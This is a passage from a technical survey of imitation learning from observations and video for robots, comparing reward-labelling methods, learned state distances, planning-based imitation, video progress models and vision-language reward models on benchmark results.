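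$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E[V(s_0)]+\log\mathbb E_{\mu^U}\Big[\exp\!\big(R(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]-V(s)\big)\Big],$$

which avoids GAIL's contest between a classifier and a policy. The last step is weighted cloning of the archive:

$$\min_\pi\;-\,\mathbb E_{\mu^U}\big[w(s,a)\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

If two actions are recorded equally often in the same state and have exponents of 1 and −1, the clone chooses the better one 88 per cent of the time. LobsDICE takes the same approach but compares pairs of successive states, so it can distinguish clockwise from anticlockwise motion even when the states don't include velocities.

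The ratio is infinite when the expert visits a state that the archive lacks, because $\mu^U(s)$ is then 0. Yang and colleagues point out that SMODICE requires the archive to cover every state the expert visits, which poor data may not do. A classifier would still output a finite reward for a missing state, but no recorded action would receive it. With a single demonstration, the classifier can also memorise the expert's states, as ORIL's can. *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching* therefore matches occupancies with the earth mover's distance, which stays finite when the two sets of states don't overlap.

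### One demonstration, with and without actions

Lyu and colleagues compared these approaches in their one-demonstration tests on D4RL's nine locomotion datasets. SEABO, OTR and PWIL produced reward labels for IQL, while SMODICE and LobsDICE trained policies by weighted behavior cloning. The table gives total scores.

| Method | States only | With expert actions |
|---|---|---|
| SEABO | 707.6 | 713.3 |
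| OTR | 685.6 | 675.8 |
| LobsDICE | 531.8 | not applicable |
| SMODICE | 440.8 | 450.6 |
| PWIL | 2.7 | 626.1 |

Without the actions, SEABO lost 5.7 points and SMODICE lost 9.8, while OTR gained 9.8. Spread over nine datasets, these differences are within the variation between training runs. This is unsurprising because torques in these simulations change the joint velocities, which are part of the state, so you can infer most of what the actor did from two successive states. The results would probably be worse for a task like pressing a mug against a wall, but these datasets don't test that.

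Both DICE methods scored much lower than SEABO and OTR. SMODICE scored lower even than plain cloning of the whole archive, which totals 466.7. Its low total comes mainly from Walker2d, where it scored 32.3 on the medium-expert data, against 106.6 for LobsDICE. On the six datasets that don't use Walker2d, SMODICE was ahead of LobsDICE by about 32 points in total. Because the DICE methods don't use IQL, the comparison can't show whether their low scores come from their density-ratio reward or from their way of training the policy.

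PWIL's failure without actions is harder to explain. It scored between −2.4 and 2.7 on every dataset, about as well as a random policy. Lyu and colleagues note that Luo and colleagues had also seen it fail in this setting. Missing information is an unlikely cause, because SEABO and OTR succeeded with the same states and the same learner.

Even an uninformative reward shouldn't have lowered IQL's score so much. With a constant reward, IQL would treat all recorded actions about the same, so it would roughly clone the archive. On the medium-expert data for Walker2d, plain cloning and UDS, whose rewards are mostly zero, both scored 107.5, but PWIL scored 0.2.

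A policy that can't reproduce even the archive's ordinary behaviour suggests that training itself broke down. For example, the rewards may have been on an extreme scale, or settings meant for state-action pairs may not have suited states alone. One could test this conjecture by checking the range of PWIL's rewards and retraining with them rescaled. Until somebody does, the score of 2.7 is poor evidence that greedy matching needs actions.

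### Learning the distance between states

Methods that compare states depend on how they measure distance. Suppose a thin partition divides the shelf, and the mug belongs on the left side. Straight-line distance favours a mug just to the right of the partition, 2 cm from its goal, over one on the left that is 10 cm away. But the arm would have to lift the first mug out and over the partition, whereas it would only need to push the second.

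The method of Yang and colleagues, LWAIL, first learns a better distance from random behaviour. It trains a network to estimate

$$V(s,s_+,z)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb 1[s_t=s_+]\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\ \text{heading for }z\right],$$

the discounted number of visits to state $s_+$ by an agent that starts in $s$ and tries to reach $z$. If the agent passes through $s_+$ once, ten steps from now, the value at $\gamma=0.99$ is about 0.90. The network must express its estimate as a product, $\phi(s)^{\!\top}T(z)\,\psi(s_+)$, so everything it knows about the starting state has to go into the list of numbers $\phi(s)$. States with similar lists have similar futures. The two sides of the partition lead to different places, at least for the next few steps, so their lists should differ.

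This stage does not need action or reward data. Yang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of successive states from random behaviour, which is a hundredth of the amount of practice that followed.

In the second stage, the agent practises online and a critic $f$ learns to give high values to the agent's state pairs and low values to the expert's. The reward is $\sigma\big(-f(\phi(s),\phi(s'))\big)$, where the sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps it between 0 and 1. As in Noise-Guided Transport, a limit on how steeply $f$ can change makes the critic estimate an earth mover's distance. The limit applies per unit of distance between the critic's inputs, so giving the critic $\phi(s)$ instead of $s$ replaces the straight-line distance between states with the learned distance.

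The table gives normalised scores after a million steps of practice with one expert trajectory, averaged over five training runs. DIFO and OPOLO are both related to GAIfO. DIFO uses a diffusion model as its classifier, and OPOLO can reuse old practice data. WDAIL uses the expert's actions to help estimate the earth mover's distance.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
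| LWAIL | 108.8 | 90.4 | 106.5 | 90.5 | 99.1 |
| LWAIL without the learned distance | 108.3 | 86.0 | 62.4 | 40.7 | 74.4 |
| DIFO | 98.5 | 78.6 | 99.4 | 93.5 | 92.5 |
| OPOLO | 99.2 | 59.0 | 37.1 | 129.5 | 81.2 |
| GAIfO | 58.7 | 29.8 | 52.7 | 13.0 | 38.6 |
| WDAIL (with actions) | 107.7 | 38.3 | 126.1 | 87.6 | 89.9 |

LWAIL has the best average and varies less between runs than DIFO. On Ant, however, it scores well below OPOLO and also below the expert's score of 117. The learned distance made almost no difference on Hopper but a large one on Walker2d and Ant.

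However, this representation doesn't help every method. When Yang and colleagues added it to WDAIL, that method averaged 53.0, compared with 89.9 in the main table, and scored 3.4 on Ant. They conclude that the representation works best with the training method they chose, so it is unclear how much of LWAIL's success is due to the distance alone.

The maze results provide clearer evidence. In a medium-sized maze where a simulated point had to reach a goal, LWAIL scored 144.6 with the learned distance and 117.9 without it. When the starting positions varied slightly, the scores were 143.4 and −17.0. The learned distance thus helped most in states that the demonstration didn't contain. But in the simplest AntMaze layout, LWAIL reached the goal only about a third of the time, scoring 34.8. SMODICE scored 44.4, although the two results overlap given the variation between runs.

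LWAIL's theory assumes a nearly deterministic environment. When small random disturbances were added to the actions in a test, the average score fell only from 95.8 to 92.3. Larger disturbances, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on actions that range from −1 to 1, cut it to 46.2. Such disturbances would make the tasks harder for any method, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing actions alone.

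### Planning with the learned reward

A robot that can predict the effects of its actions doesn't need the expert's. It can imagine several courses of action and choose the one whose predicted states look most like the demonstration. Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, build this into training. Their method, MPAIL, has a GAIL-style classifier $D(s,s')$ for pairs of successive states, and it uses $\log D-\log(1-D)$ as the reward. Instead of a policy network it has a planner, which does the following at every step:

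1. It draws many random sequences of actions, centred on its previous plan.
2. It predicts the states each sequence would lead to, using a model of the robot.
3. It adds up the learned rewards along each predicted path, plus a learned estimate of the return beyond the end of the path.
4. It averages the sequences, giving exponentially more weight to those with higher totals, and executes the first action.

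The classifier then retrains on the expert's steps and the planner's latest ones. The reward is still used after training, whereas GAIL discards its reward and keeps only the policy.

Han and colleagues trained MPAIL on four demonstrations of a simulated car driving to a goal about 14 metres away. They then placed the car at random positions and angles in a square 40 metres wide, mostly far from the demonstrations. MPAIL reached the goal from many more of these positions than GAIL did, although it plans at most 3 metres ahead. Policies trained with GAIL or cloning often failed even near the demonstrated path if the car started facing the wrong way.

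MPAIL had an advantage in this test because Han and colleagues gave it an approximate model of how a car moves. A version that learned its own model also did better than GAIL far from the demonstrations, though it tended to take longer routes. In a separate task of balancing a pole on a cart, this version did no better than the methods with a policy network.

The real-world test used a small remote-controlled car and a single demonstration. The recording contained the car's position and its velocity relative to its own body, so a single state didn't show which way the car was travelling around the course. Training took place in simulation, and the car then drove without further learning. The table gives the distance from the demonstrated path and the speed over each method's best five laps. "GAIL's reward with a planner" uses the reward that GAIL learned for planning after training.

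| Method | Average distance | Largest distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.56 m | 1.29 m | 0.37 m/s |
| GAIL's reward with a planner | 0.37 m | 1.28 m | 0.30 m/s |
| MPAIL | 0.17 m | 0.76 m | 0.70 m/s |
| Expert | – | – | 1.0 m/s |

Replacing GAIL's policy with a planner reduced the average distance by a third without changing the reward. GAIL's reward therefore contained useful information that its policy had not used, although the planner needed tuning by hand. Including the planner in training more than halved the remaining distance. Han and colleagues suggest that the classifier learns a better reward because a planner is a stronger opponent. These results come from one demonstration of one course, and from each method's best laps.

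## Rewards from video

Most of the methods so far compare short lists of numbers, such as joint angles and the position of a mug. A phone video of somebody putting a mug on a shelf contains only pixels. Applying the same distance rules to each image as a long list of brightness values works badly.

### Why pixel distance fails

Suppose a camera image is a single row of five pixels. The background has a brightness of 2, the mug has a brightness of 9, and the mug belongs at the right end.

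| Image | Pixels | Distance from the expert's last image |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's last image | 2, 2, 2, 2, 9 | 0 |
| Mug at the far left | 9, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 9.9 |
| Mug one pixel short | 2, 2, 2, 9, 2 | 9.9 |
| Mug in place, brighter lamp | 7, 7, 7, 7, 14 | 11.2 |

Measured by pixel distance, a successful run under a brighter lamp can be farther from the expert's image than a complete failure in the original light. Pixel distance also doesn't show whether the mug is getting closer to its goal, since a mug one pixel short of the goal can be as far from the expert's image as one at the other end of the frame.

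Larger images make the lighting problem worse, because moving the mug still changes only two pixels while the lamp changes all of them. In a row of 100 pixels, raising every pixel's brightness by one unit gives a distance of 10, which is more than moving the mug gives.

Moving the camera shifts everything in the image, and a difference in body can be an even bigger problem. If a person gives the demonstration, their forearm may cover far more pixels than the mug, and nothing the robot does will make its gripper look like that forearm. Burnwal and colleagues describe methods for handling a change of viewpoint that collect extra recordings of both the expert and the imitator, then use them to align the two camera views.

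### Distance in a learned representation

A more common solution, which VINN and TemporalOT also use, is to compare *embeddings*, short lists of numbers that a network $\phi$ computes from the images, instead of the images. Training has to make $\phi$ keep the information that matters for the task and drop the rest.

Time-contrastive networks (TCN), a method from 2017, do this by filming the same performance with two cameras. Take one image $o$ as the anchor. The positive example $o^+$ shows the same moment from the other camera, and the negative example $o^-$ shows a different moment from the first camera. Training minimises

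$$L=\max\big(0,\;\|\phi(o)-\phi(o^+)\|^2-\|\phi(o)-\phi(o^-)\|^2+m\big),$$

where the margin $m$ sets how much closer the positive must be. If the squared distances are 0.5 to the positive and 0.2 to the negative, the loss is 0.5 for $m=0.2$. If training changes them to 0.1 and 0.9, the loss is 0.

The anchor and the negative have the same background, viewpoint and lamp, so the network can tell them apart only by what has changed, such as the position of the mug. The anchor and the positive look quite different, so the network must learn to ignore the viewpoint.

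XIRL, from 2021, extends the idea to different bodies. It trains on videos of several bodies doing the same task and matches moments at the same stage across videos. The reward is the negative distance between the current frame's embedding and the average embedding of the demonstrations' last frames.

VIP, from 2022, trains on a large collection of human videos so that the distance to a goal image behaves like a value function. Its reward for a step is the amount by which this distance falls:

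$$r_t=\|\phi(o_t)-\phi(g)\|-\|\phi(o_{t+1})-\phi(g)\|,$$

with $g$ for the goal image. If the distances along a run are 10, 7, 7 and 4, the rewards are 3, 0 and 3. Waiting earns nothing, and going back costs what going forward earned. This is the shaping formula from earlier with $\gamma=1$.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SARM* that a single goal image is a poor guide for tasks with several stages. To fold a crumpled T-shirt, for example, a robot must first spread it out. But a crumpled shirt may look more like the small folded bundle than a flat shirt does, so spreading it out could lower a reward based on similarity to the goal image.

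Recent methods often skip this training and use a general image network with fixed weights, as ReGIL does with DINOv3. This is useful when a laboratory has only one demonstration, which is too little data to train an image network. However, a general network's training doesn't ensure that it represents the object that matters, as TemporalOT's trouble with the brown block showed.

### Covering the stages in order

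Even with a good embedding, timing remains a problem. A person may put the mug on the shelf in three seconds, while a robot may need twenty. TemporalOT and Seg-Match assume similar speeds. ReGIL's alignment allows different speeds but gives full reward to an agent that stops halfway.

Huey and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, define success as covering every frame of the demonstration in the right order, at any speed. Their reward, ORCA (ordered coverage alignment), is high if the agent has already covered all the earlier frames and now matches the last one. It can be computed in three steps:

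1. Turn the distance between the agent's image at step $t$ and expert frame $j$ into a match score between 0 and 1, such as $P_{t,j}=e^{-d}$.
2. Fill in a table of how well the agent has covered the first $j$ frames by step $t$:
$$C_{t,j}=\max\{C_{t-1,j},\;C_{t,j-1}\,P_{t,j}\}.$$
3. Pay the reward $r_t=C_{t,T_e-1}\,P_{t,T_e}$, where $T_e$ is the number of expert frames.

The maximum in the second step lets the agent keep credit for frames it has already covered, so a pause costs nothing. The product means that frame $j$ counts only as far as the agent has covered the frames before it. (For the first frame, the table holds the best match so far.)

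On the rail, with an expert path of 0, 1, 2, the rewards are:

| Agent's path | Rewards |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.05, 0.37, 1 |
| 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.37, 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.05, 0.14, 0.05 |
| 0, 2, 2 | 0.05, 0.37, 0.37 |

The hesitant agent in the second row reaches the full reward one step late. The agent that never moves stays at 0.05, and the one that travels backwards does too, except for a small rise in the middle. The last agent skips position 1 and never earns more than 0.37, however long it waits at the end.

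When the demonstrations' timing differed from the agent's, ORCA achieved an average normalised return of 0.50 on Meta-World, compared with 0.11 for the best method that matches single frames. On simulated humanoid tasks, the average return rose from 6.55 to 43.3. The agents trained on TemporalOT's reward before switching to ORCA's, so ORCA's reward alone did not produce these results.

A head start could help because coverage is a product of scores over many frames. If the agent matches each of 100 frames with a score of 0.95, its coverage is $0.95^{100}\approx0.006$, close to what a much worse run would get. ORCA's reward depends on the agent's past, as PWIL's does.

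### Models that estimate progress

ORCA still needs a video of the task at hand. Another approach is to train a network on videos of many tasks to estimate how much of a task a run has completed, and then apply it to a new task. The network takes a video and usually a written instruction, such as "put the mug on the shelf". It outputs either a score that rises from 0 at the start to 1 at completion or a rating on a short scale.

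The easiest training label to obtain is elapsed time. Frame $t$ of a successful recording with $T$ frames gets the label $t/T$. Chen and colleagues found this inadequate for folding T-shirts, because flattening the shirt takes much longer in some recordings than in others. A fully flattened shirt could get any label from 0.2 to 0.8.

The SARM model uses stages that people have marked in the recordings. If flattening takes 40 per cent of the time on average and folding takes 60 per cent, the end of flattening always gets the label 0.4 and the midpoint of folding gets $0.4+0.5\times0.6=0.7$, however long either stage took in a particular recording. The network first identifies the stage and then estimates progress within it, using image features from CLIP, a fixed network trained to match images with captions.

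Chen and colleagues trained SARM on 200 recordings with detailed stage marks and 500 with coarse ones, holding out a tenth for testing. They then used it to sort 36 new robot runs into successes, partial successes and failures. SARM sorted 35 correctly, compared with 27 for ReWiND, a model trained on elapsed time.

They used the scores to improve behaviour cloning. Each short stretch of a recording gets a training weight that depends on how much progress it shows. The table shows successful folds in 12 trials after training on up to 200 hours of demonstrations.

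| Training method | From a flat shirt | From a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning everything | 1 | 0 |
| Cloning only recordings under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| Weights from ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| Weights from SARM | 10 | 8 |

Discarding the slow recordings, without any reward model, achieved much of the gain on the flat shirt but none on the crumpled shirt, where SARM's weights made the largest difference. Still, this is a lot of data for one task, and a new task would need new stage marks. *SARM2* (2026) tries to remove the need for new marks by replacing each task's stages with a general set of 22 categories of basic action.

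### Reward models for tasks they haven't seen

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) and *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) present reward models designed to work on a new task without a demonstration of it. Both start from a *vision-language model*, a large network already trained on images and text, and train it further on robot videos.

The main difficulty is that public robot datasets contain mostly successes, and a model trained only on successes can learn to score everything highly. Lee and colleagues created failure examples from successes in two ways. They paired videos with different instructions, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a failure to clean the pot. They also cut videos short, before the task was finished. With some real failures added, they had about 45,000 training examples, each scored from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect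 completion).

The test set has 2,831 examples with task descriptions that don't occur in training, and a person checked every mark. The larger RoboReward model was off by 0.67 marks on average, the best result among 22 models. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, by 0.91. Without the artificial failures, the error of the smaller RoboReward model rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

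Lee and colleagues then used the marks as rewards for a real robot arm that practised two new tasks. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person's judgement | 75% | 90% |

Robometer learns from far more data, with over a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot. Many of these are failures that nobody has scored. Liang and colleagues train the model to pick which of two videos better completes the instruction, so they don't have to invent progress labels for the failures. These comparisons are easy to label when one video is a success and the other a failure. They also play parts of successful videos backwards to give the model examples of progress being undone.

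The model was tested on 976 recordings from three institutions, none of them in the training data. One test measured how well its final scores ranked failures, partial successes and successes at the same task, using the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Training on progress labels alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding the failed recordings raised it to 0.64. RoboReward's two models scored 0.50 and 0.47.

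On a real robot arm, Robometer's rewards raised the success rate on one task from 20 to 85 per cent within 45 minutes, compared with 55 per cent for the smaller RoboReward model. These models can provide rewards without demonstrations of the new task, but the robot started from a policy trained on many other demonstrations.

Robometer could also label an archive like the mug laboratory's. Liang and colleagues trained IQL on a mixture of expert and clumsy recordings from a robot absent from Robometer's training data. They compared Robometer's labels with RoboReward's and with a reward given only for success. Across two tasks, Robometer's labels gave on average 2.4 times the success rate of the better alternative on each task.

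### When progress goes backwards

Labels based on elapsed time assume that every moment of a successful recording is better than the one before. Suppose an operator takes 100 frames to shelve the mug, but the arm loses its grip at frame 50 and regains it at frame 70. Frame 45 gets the label 0.45 and frame 60 gets 0.60, although the arm holds the mug only at frame 45. If the operator also pauses for ten of the 100 frames, the label still rises by 0.1 during the pause. Stage marks help with differences in speed, but SARM's labels still rise steadily within each stage.

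*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses operators' mistakes as training data. In its method, ReTVL (retry-supervised value learning), an annotator marks only the frame at which the operator starts to correct a mistake. The method assumes that progress fell just before this frame and rose just after it.

Frames far from a mark keep their elapsed-time labels. Around a mark, ReTVL draws pairs of moments in which one should have a higher value than the other, and minimises

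$$-\,w\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{V(h^+)-V(h^-)}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $h^+$ is the short stretch of video that should have the higher value, $h^-$ is the other stretch, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $\tau$ sets how sharp the comparison is. With $\tau=0.1$, values of 0.6 for $h^+$ and 0.5 for $h^-$ give a loss of about 0.31, and swapping the values gives about 1.31. The weight $w$ shrinks with distance from the mark because it is less clear there whether the mistake has begun or the recovery has ended.

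Qin and colleagues trained on 30 annotated recordings for each of four real-robot tasks and tested on 20 others. They compared ReTVL with Robometer, TOPReward and RECAP-Value. TOPReward's score is the probability that a vision-language model answers "true" when asked whether the task is complete. RECAP-Value is trained on the time left until success. The first column measures how closely the score follows elapsed time in clean successes. The other columns measure how reliably the model scores moments before a mistake, and moments after recovery, higher than the moment of correction.

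| Model | Follows elapsed time | Before above correction | After above correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 0.329 | 0.917 |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 0.086 | 0.828 |
| RECAP-Value | 0.985 | 0.296 | 0.854 |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 0.740 | 0.967 |

A reward that only tracked elapsed time would score perfectly in the first and last columns and 0 in the middle one. Robometer comes closest to this pattern, even though its training included reversed videos. A high correlation with time, a standard test in this field, is therefore weak evidence that a model detects mistakes.

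ReTVL had the advantage of the extra marks, but the comparisons also seem to matter. When Qin and colleagues used the same marks to manually add a dip to the progress labels, the middle score fell from 0.740 to 0.486.

Qin and colleagues then used the values to weight behaviour cloning, much as SARM does. Across 80 robot trials, plain cloning succeeded 41 per cent of the time, weights from RECAP-Value raised this to 63 per cent, and weights from ReTVL raised it to 80 per cent. On recordings with mistakes, RECAP-Value gave the bad actions an average weight of 0.54, and ReTVL gave them 0.11. They note that the method assumes that corrections work, so a correction that also fails could mislead it. They haven't yet used it to reward a robot as it practises.

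### False successes

Practice is a harder test of a reward model, because the robot can discover behaviour that earns a high score without doing the task. Lee and colleagues found crude scoring errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. It gave 5 out of 5 to a video in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and when asked to describe the video, it described fingers closing around the handle. It gave a 2 to another video in which the drawer did open.

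*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports how such errors affected an agent that practised a nut-assembly task with a vision-language model as its only source of reward. The predicted reward kept rising, but the agent never completed the task. Paraphrasing the instruction can also lead to contradictory rewards for the same run, according to *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026).

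In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that is harder to notice than a complete one, because training appears to work. (This Luo is not the first author of the OTR paper.) A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. Before training, it succeeded in 17.2 per cent of runs and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1 per cent. The table shows how these rates changed, in percentage points, after training with different rewards.

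| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both reward models appear to have worked if we look only at the success rate. Robometer also passes the usual accuracy test, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. But most failures are easy to recognise because little happens in them. When the failed run opens the wrong drawer, Robometer scores the success higher only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

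Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that keeps the new policy close to the old one. In the best such policy, each outcome's frequency is proportional to its old frequency times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the outcome's reward and $\beta$ sets how closely the policy must stay to the old one. Suppose successes and wrong drawers both score 0.6, other failures score 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Starting shares of 17, 14 and 69 per cent become about 27, 23 and 50 per cent. Wrong drawers become more common, even without outscoring success, because they outscore the many runs in which little happens.

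The effect also appeared on a real arm running the policies trained in simulation. The wrong-drawer rate was 8.3 per cent before training, 24.2 per cent after training with Robometer and 10.0 per cent after training with the simulator's signal.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube, but its initial policy chose between the cubes by their position, so a wrong stack mostly took the place of a correct one. Wrong stacks should therefore become more common only if they scored higher than correct ones. Luo and colleagues used this to predict which of three cube arrangements would lead to more wrong stacks. Training raised wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and did not raise them in the other two.

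They fix this by scoring each run again on altered images, in which every object the instruction doesn't name is back where it started. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's signal. This is easy in a simulator, which tracks every object's position and can render the scene again. With only camera recordings, it would require a reliable way to edit the video.

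The check needs only runs of the initial policy, sorted by outcome, and the reward model's average score for each outcome. If the laboratory's archive included attempts that put a bowl on the shelf instead of the mug, researchers could compare their scores with those of the other attempts before training. If the bowl attempts scored well above the attempts that a new policy could replace with them, the new policy would probably put the bowl on the shelf more often.

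## How much of the success comes from the reward

Lyu and colleagues found that IQL scored 713.3 on the nine locomotion datasets with reward labels from one demonstration, and 692.4 with the true rewards. This is surprising because the benchmark computes its scores from the true rewards. Closeness to a good run may be an easier signal to learn from. But the score also depends on which run serves as the demonstration, which learner trains on the labels, and what the archive contains. Any of these can raise the score and make the labels look more effective than they are.

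### Choosing the demonstration

The mug laboratory's demonstration came from an operator who knew the task. For the locomotion datasets, Lyu et al. and Dong et al. follow the OTR paper and use the run with the highest true return as the demonstration, so the labels still depend on the true rewards. The medium data for Hopper contain a million steps in runs that average 457 steps, so the demonstration is the best of about 2,200 runs.

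The table compares the chosen run with the whole dataset's average score, taken from *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023).

| Dataset | Dataset average | Chosen demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 99.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 98.6 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 14.8 | 89.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 45.0 |
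| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 27.2 | 42.4 |

Choosing a good run as the demonstration is reasonable, since an operator's recording would be good too. But the chosen run is easier to learn from than an operator's would be. It comes from the same body and nearly the same controllers as the rest of the data. It also stays in the archive, so the learner has at least one complete run, including its actions, at distance 0 from the demonstration. An operator's recording might pass through states that no archive run visits.

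Lyu and colleagues mention that one could use a separate expert instead. The labelling method CLUE does this and has a total score of 714.5. However, Dong and colleagues point out that CLUE also needs more than one demonstration and tunes its squashing for each dataset, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of changing the expert.

The nine chosen runs have a total score of 785.2. SEABO scores 713.3, which is better than IQL with the true rewards but 72 points below the runs it was given. The best run in a dataset was probably helped by luck, so a policy that had learned the same behaviour might average a little less. IQL with the true rewards also scores well below the best runs in its own data, which makes it an easier baseline to match.

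### Copying the best runs

Cloning the best tenth of each dataset scored 666.2 in total without any reward labels. Splitting the totals by type of data shows where the labels made a difference. Each entry is the sum of the scores for the three bodies that Lyu and colleagues tested.

| Method | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning everything | 170.8 | 80.7 | 215.2 |
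| Cloning the best tenth | 174.4 | 179.0 | 312.8 |
| IQL with true rewards | 191.9 | 212.7 | 287.8 |
| IQL with SEABO's labels | 206.6 | 209.0 | 297.7 |

On the medium-expert data, cloning the best runs beat IQL with either kind of reward. Half of the steps in that data come from an expert, so a learner mainly has to pick those out. On the medium data, selecting the best runs hardly helped, and IQL with SEABO's labels scored 32 points higher. Hopper accounts for 24 of those points.

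Without true returns, the laboratory could rank its old attempts by their average distance from the demonstration and use behavior cloning on the closest tenth. If this scored nearly as well as SEABO, the reward labels would mostly be useful for finding good runs, and the reinforcement learning stage would add little.

### Four rules with the same learner

Dong and colleagues compared four labelling rules on 32 benchmarks (23 D4RL datasets and nine Meta-World tasks). The rules were distance to the nearest expert state, plain optimal transport, TemporalOT and Seg-Match. In the D4RL tests with IQL, they used the same learner settings for every rule and averaged results over ten training runs. The table gives total scores.

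| Labels for IQL | Locomotion | Adroit | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 709.1 | 147.9 | 390.3 |
| Seg-Match | 708.7 | 133.7 | 383.9 |
| TemporalOT | 695.3 | 139.9 | 382.7 |
| Nearest distance | 679.3 | 129.0 | 403.9 |
| Transport | 661.6 | 137.1 | 385.2 |
| No labels (cloning everything) | 453.6 | 128.8 | 103.3 |

On locomotion, Seg-Match performs as well as the true rewards, and the rules that take temporal order into account do better than the two that ignore it. But most of the differences come from a few unstable results. Nearest distance trails Seg-Match by 29 points, 25 of which come from the medium-expert data for Hopper. It averaged 82.7 there with a standard deviation of 37.7, which suggests that a few of the ten training runs collapsed. Transport trails mostly because of the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, where its standard deviations are about 20.

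On Adroit, nearest distance did no better than cloning the whole dataset. The pen scores vary so much between training runs that the ranking of the four rules is not very informative. In AntMaze, where the data consist largely of trips to other places, all four rules score much higher than cloning.

These results use cosine distance. With Euclidean distance, the ranking on locomotion changes, with Transport at 698.2, nearest distance at 692.3, Seg-Match at 690.5 and TemporalOT at 660.2. Nearly all of TemporalOT's drop comes from the HalfCheetah medium-expert data, where its score falls from 89.5 to 58.5. Nearest distance also loses its lead in AntMaze. Because the ranking depends so much on the distance measure, it is weak evidence for any of the rules.

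The experimental set-up matters too. IQL with the true rewards scored 692.4 in the tests by Lyu and colleagues and 709.1 in those by Dong and colleagues, who normalised the states and averaged the last four evaluations of each run instead of taking the last one. SEABO's advantage over the true rewards was 20.9 points, not much more than the 16.7-point difference between these two baseline scores.

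### Other learners

Dong and colleagues then replaced IQL with ReBRAC. For each dataset and rule, they tried 25 combinations of the two settings that keep the policy close to the data and reported the best result. All four rules scored about the same on locomotion, with 752.5 for transport, 758.1 for nearest distance, 758.9 for Seg-Match and 759.1 for TemporalOT. ReBRAC with the true rewards scored 796.2, according to the paper that introduced it.

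Most of the gap between true rewards and labels comes from HalfCheetah. Scores on its three datasets total 217.7 with the true rewards and between 183.8 and 191.8 with the labelling rules. On the medium data, where the best recorded run scored 45.0, ReBRAC reached 65.6 with the true rewards and between 44.5 and 50.8 with labels. SEABO's labels had a similar limit with IQL, because a proximity reward is highest on the demonstrated path. On Hopper and Walker2d together, the labels lowered the total by only 3 to 12 points.

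The laboratory couldn't tune ReBRAC in this way, because finding the best of 25 policies requires the true rewards or many trials on the arm. With ReBRAC's default settings, which its developers had tuned for the true rewards, nearest distance scored 748.4, TemporalOT 731.4, transport 728.6 and Seg-Match 680.4. Seg-Match was the best rule with IQL but the worst with ReBRAC, mainly because it scored 2.4 on the medium data for HalfCheetah.

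Outside locomotion, Dong and colleagues tuned ReBRAC only for transport and Seg-Match. The table adds up their scores on the two pen datasets and the six AntMaze datasets.

| Rewards for tuned ReBRAC | Pen | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 195.3 | 461.2 |
| Transport | 152.1 | 330.3 |
| Seg-Match | 116.8 | 356.3 |

With only three training runs per result and standard deviations of up to 31 points, these results can't establish which of the two rules is better. But with ReBRAC, both score more than 100 points below the true rewards in AntMaze, a gap that didn't appear with IQL. ReBRAC improves on IQL by 71 points with the true rewards but does worse than IQL with either set of labels.

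Part of the problem may be that the settings suit a different kind of reward. ReBRAC normally uses a discount of 0.999 in AntMaze, so that the single reward at the goal still counts hundreds of steps earlier. The four labelling rules give a reward at every step, and all of them failed with that discount. Dong and colleagues lowered it to 0.99 for the results above.

A weak learner can also make labels look good. In AntMaze, TD3+BC scored 121.5 with Seg-Match's rewards and 87.5 with the true rewards, but almost all of both scores came from the two datasets for the smallest maze. In the other four datasets, TD3+BC nearly always failed, whichever rewards it used. On locomotion, the true rewards did better than every rule, scoring 682.9 against 599.4 to 647.3. Lyu and colleagues had found the opposite using TD3+BC with SEABO's labels, so the result can depend on details other than the learner.

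### Practising without an archive

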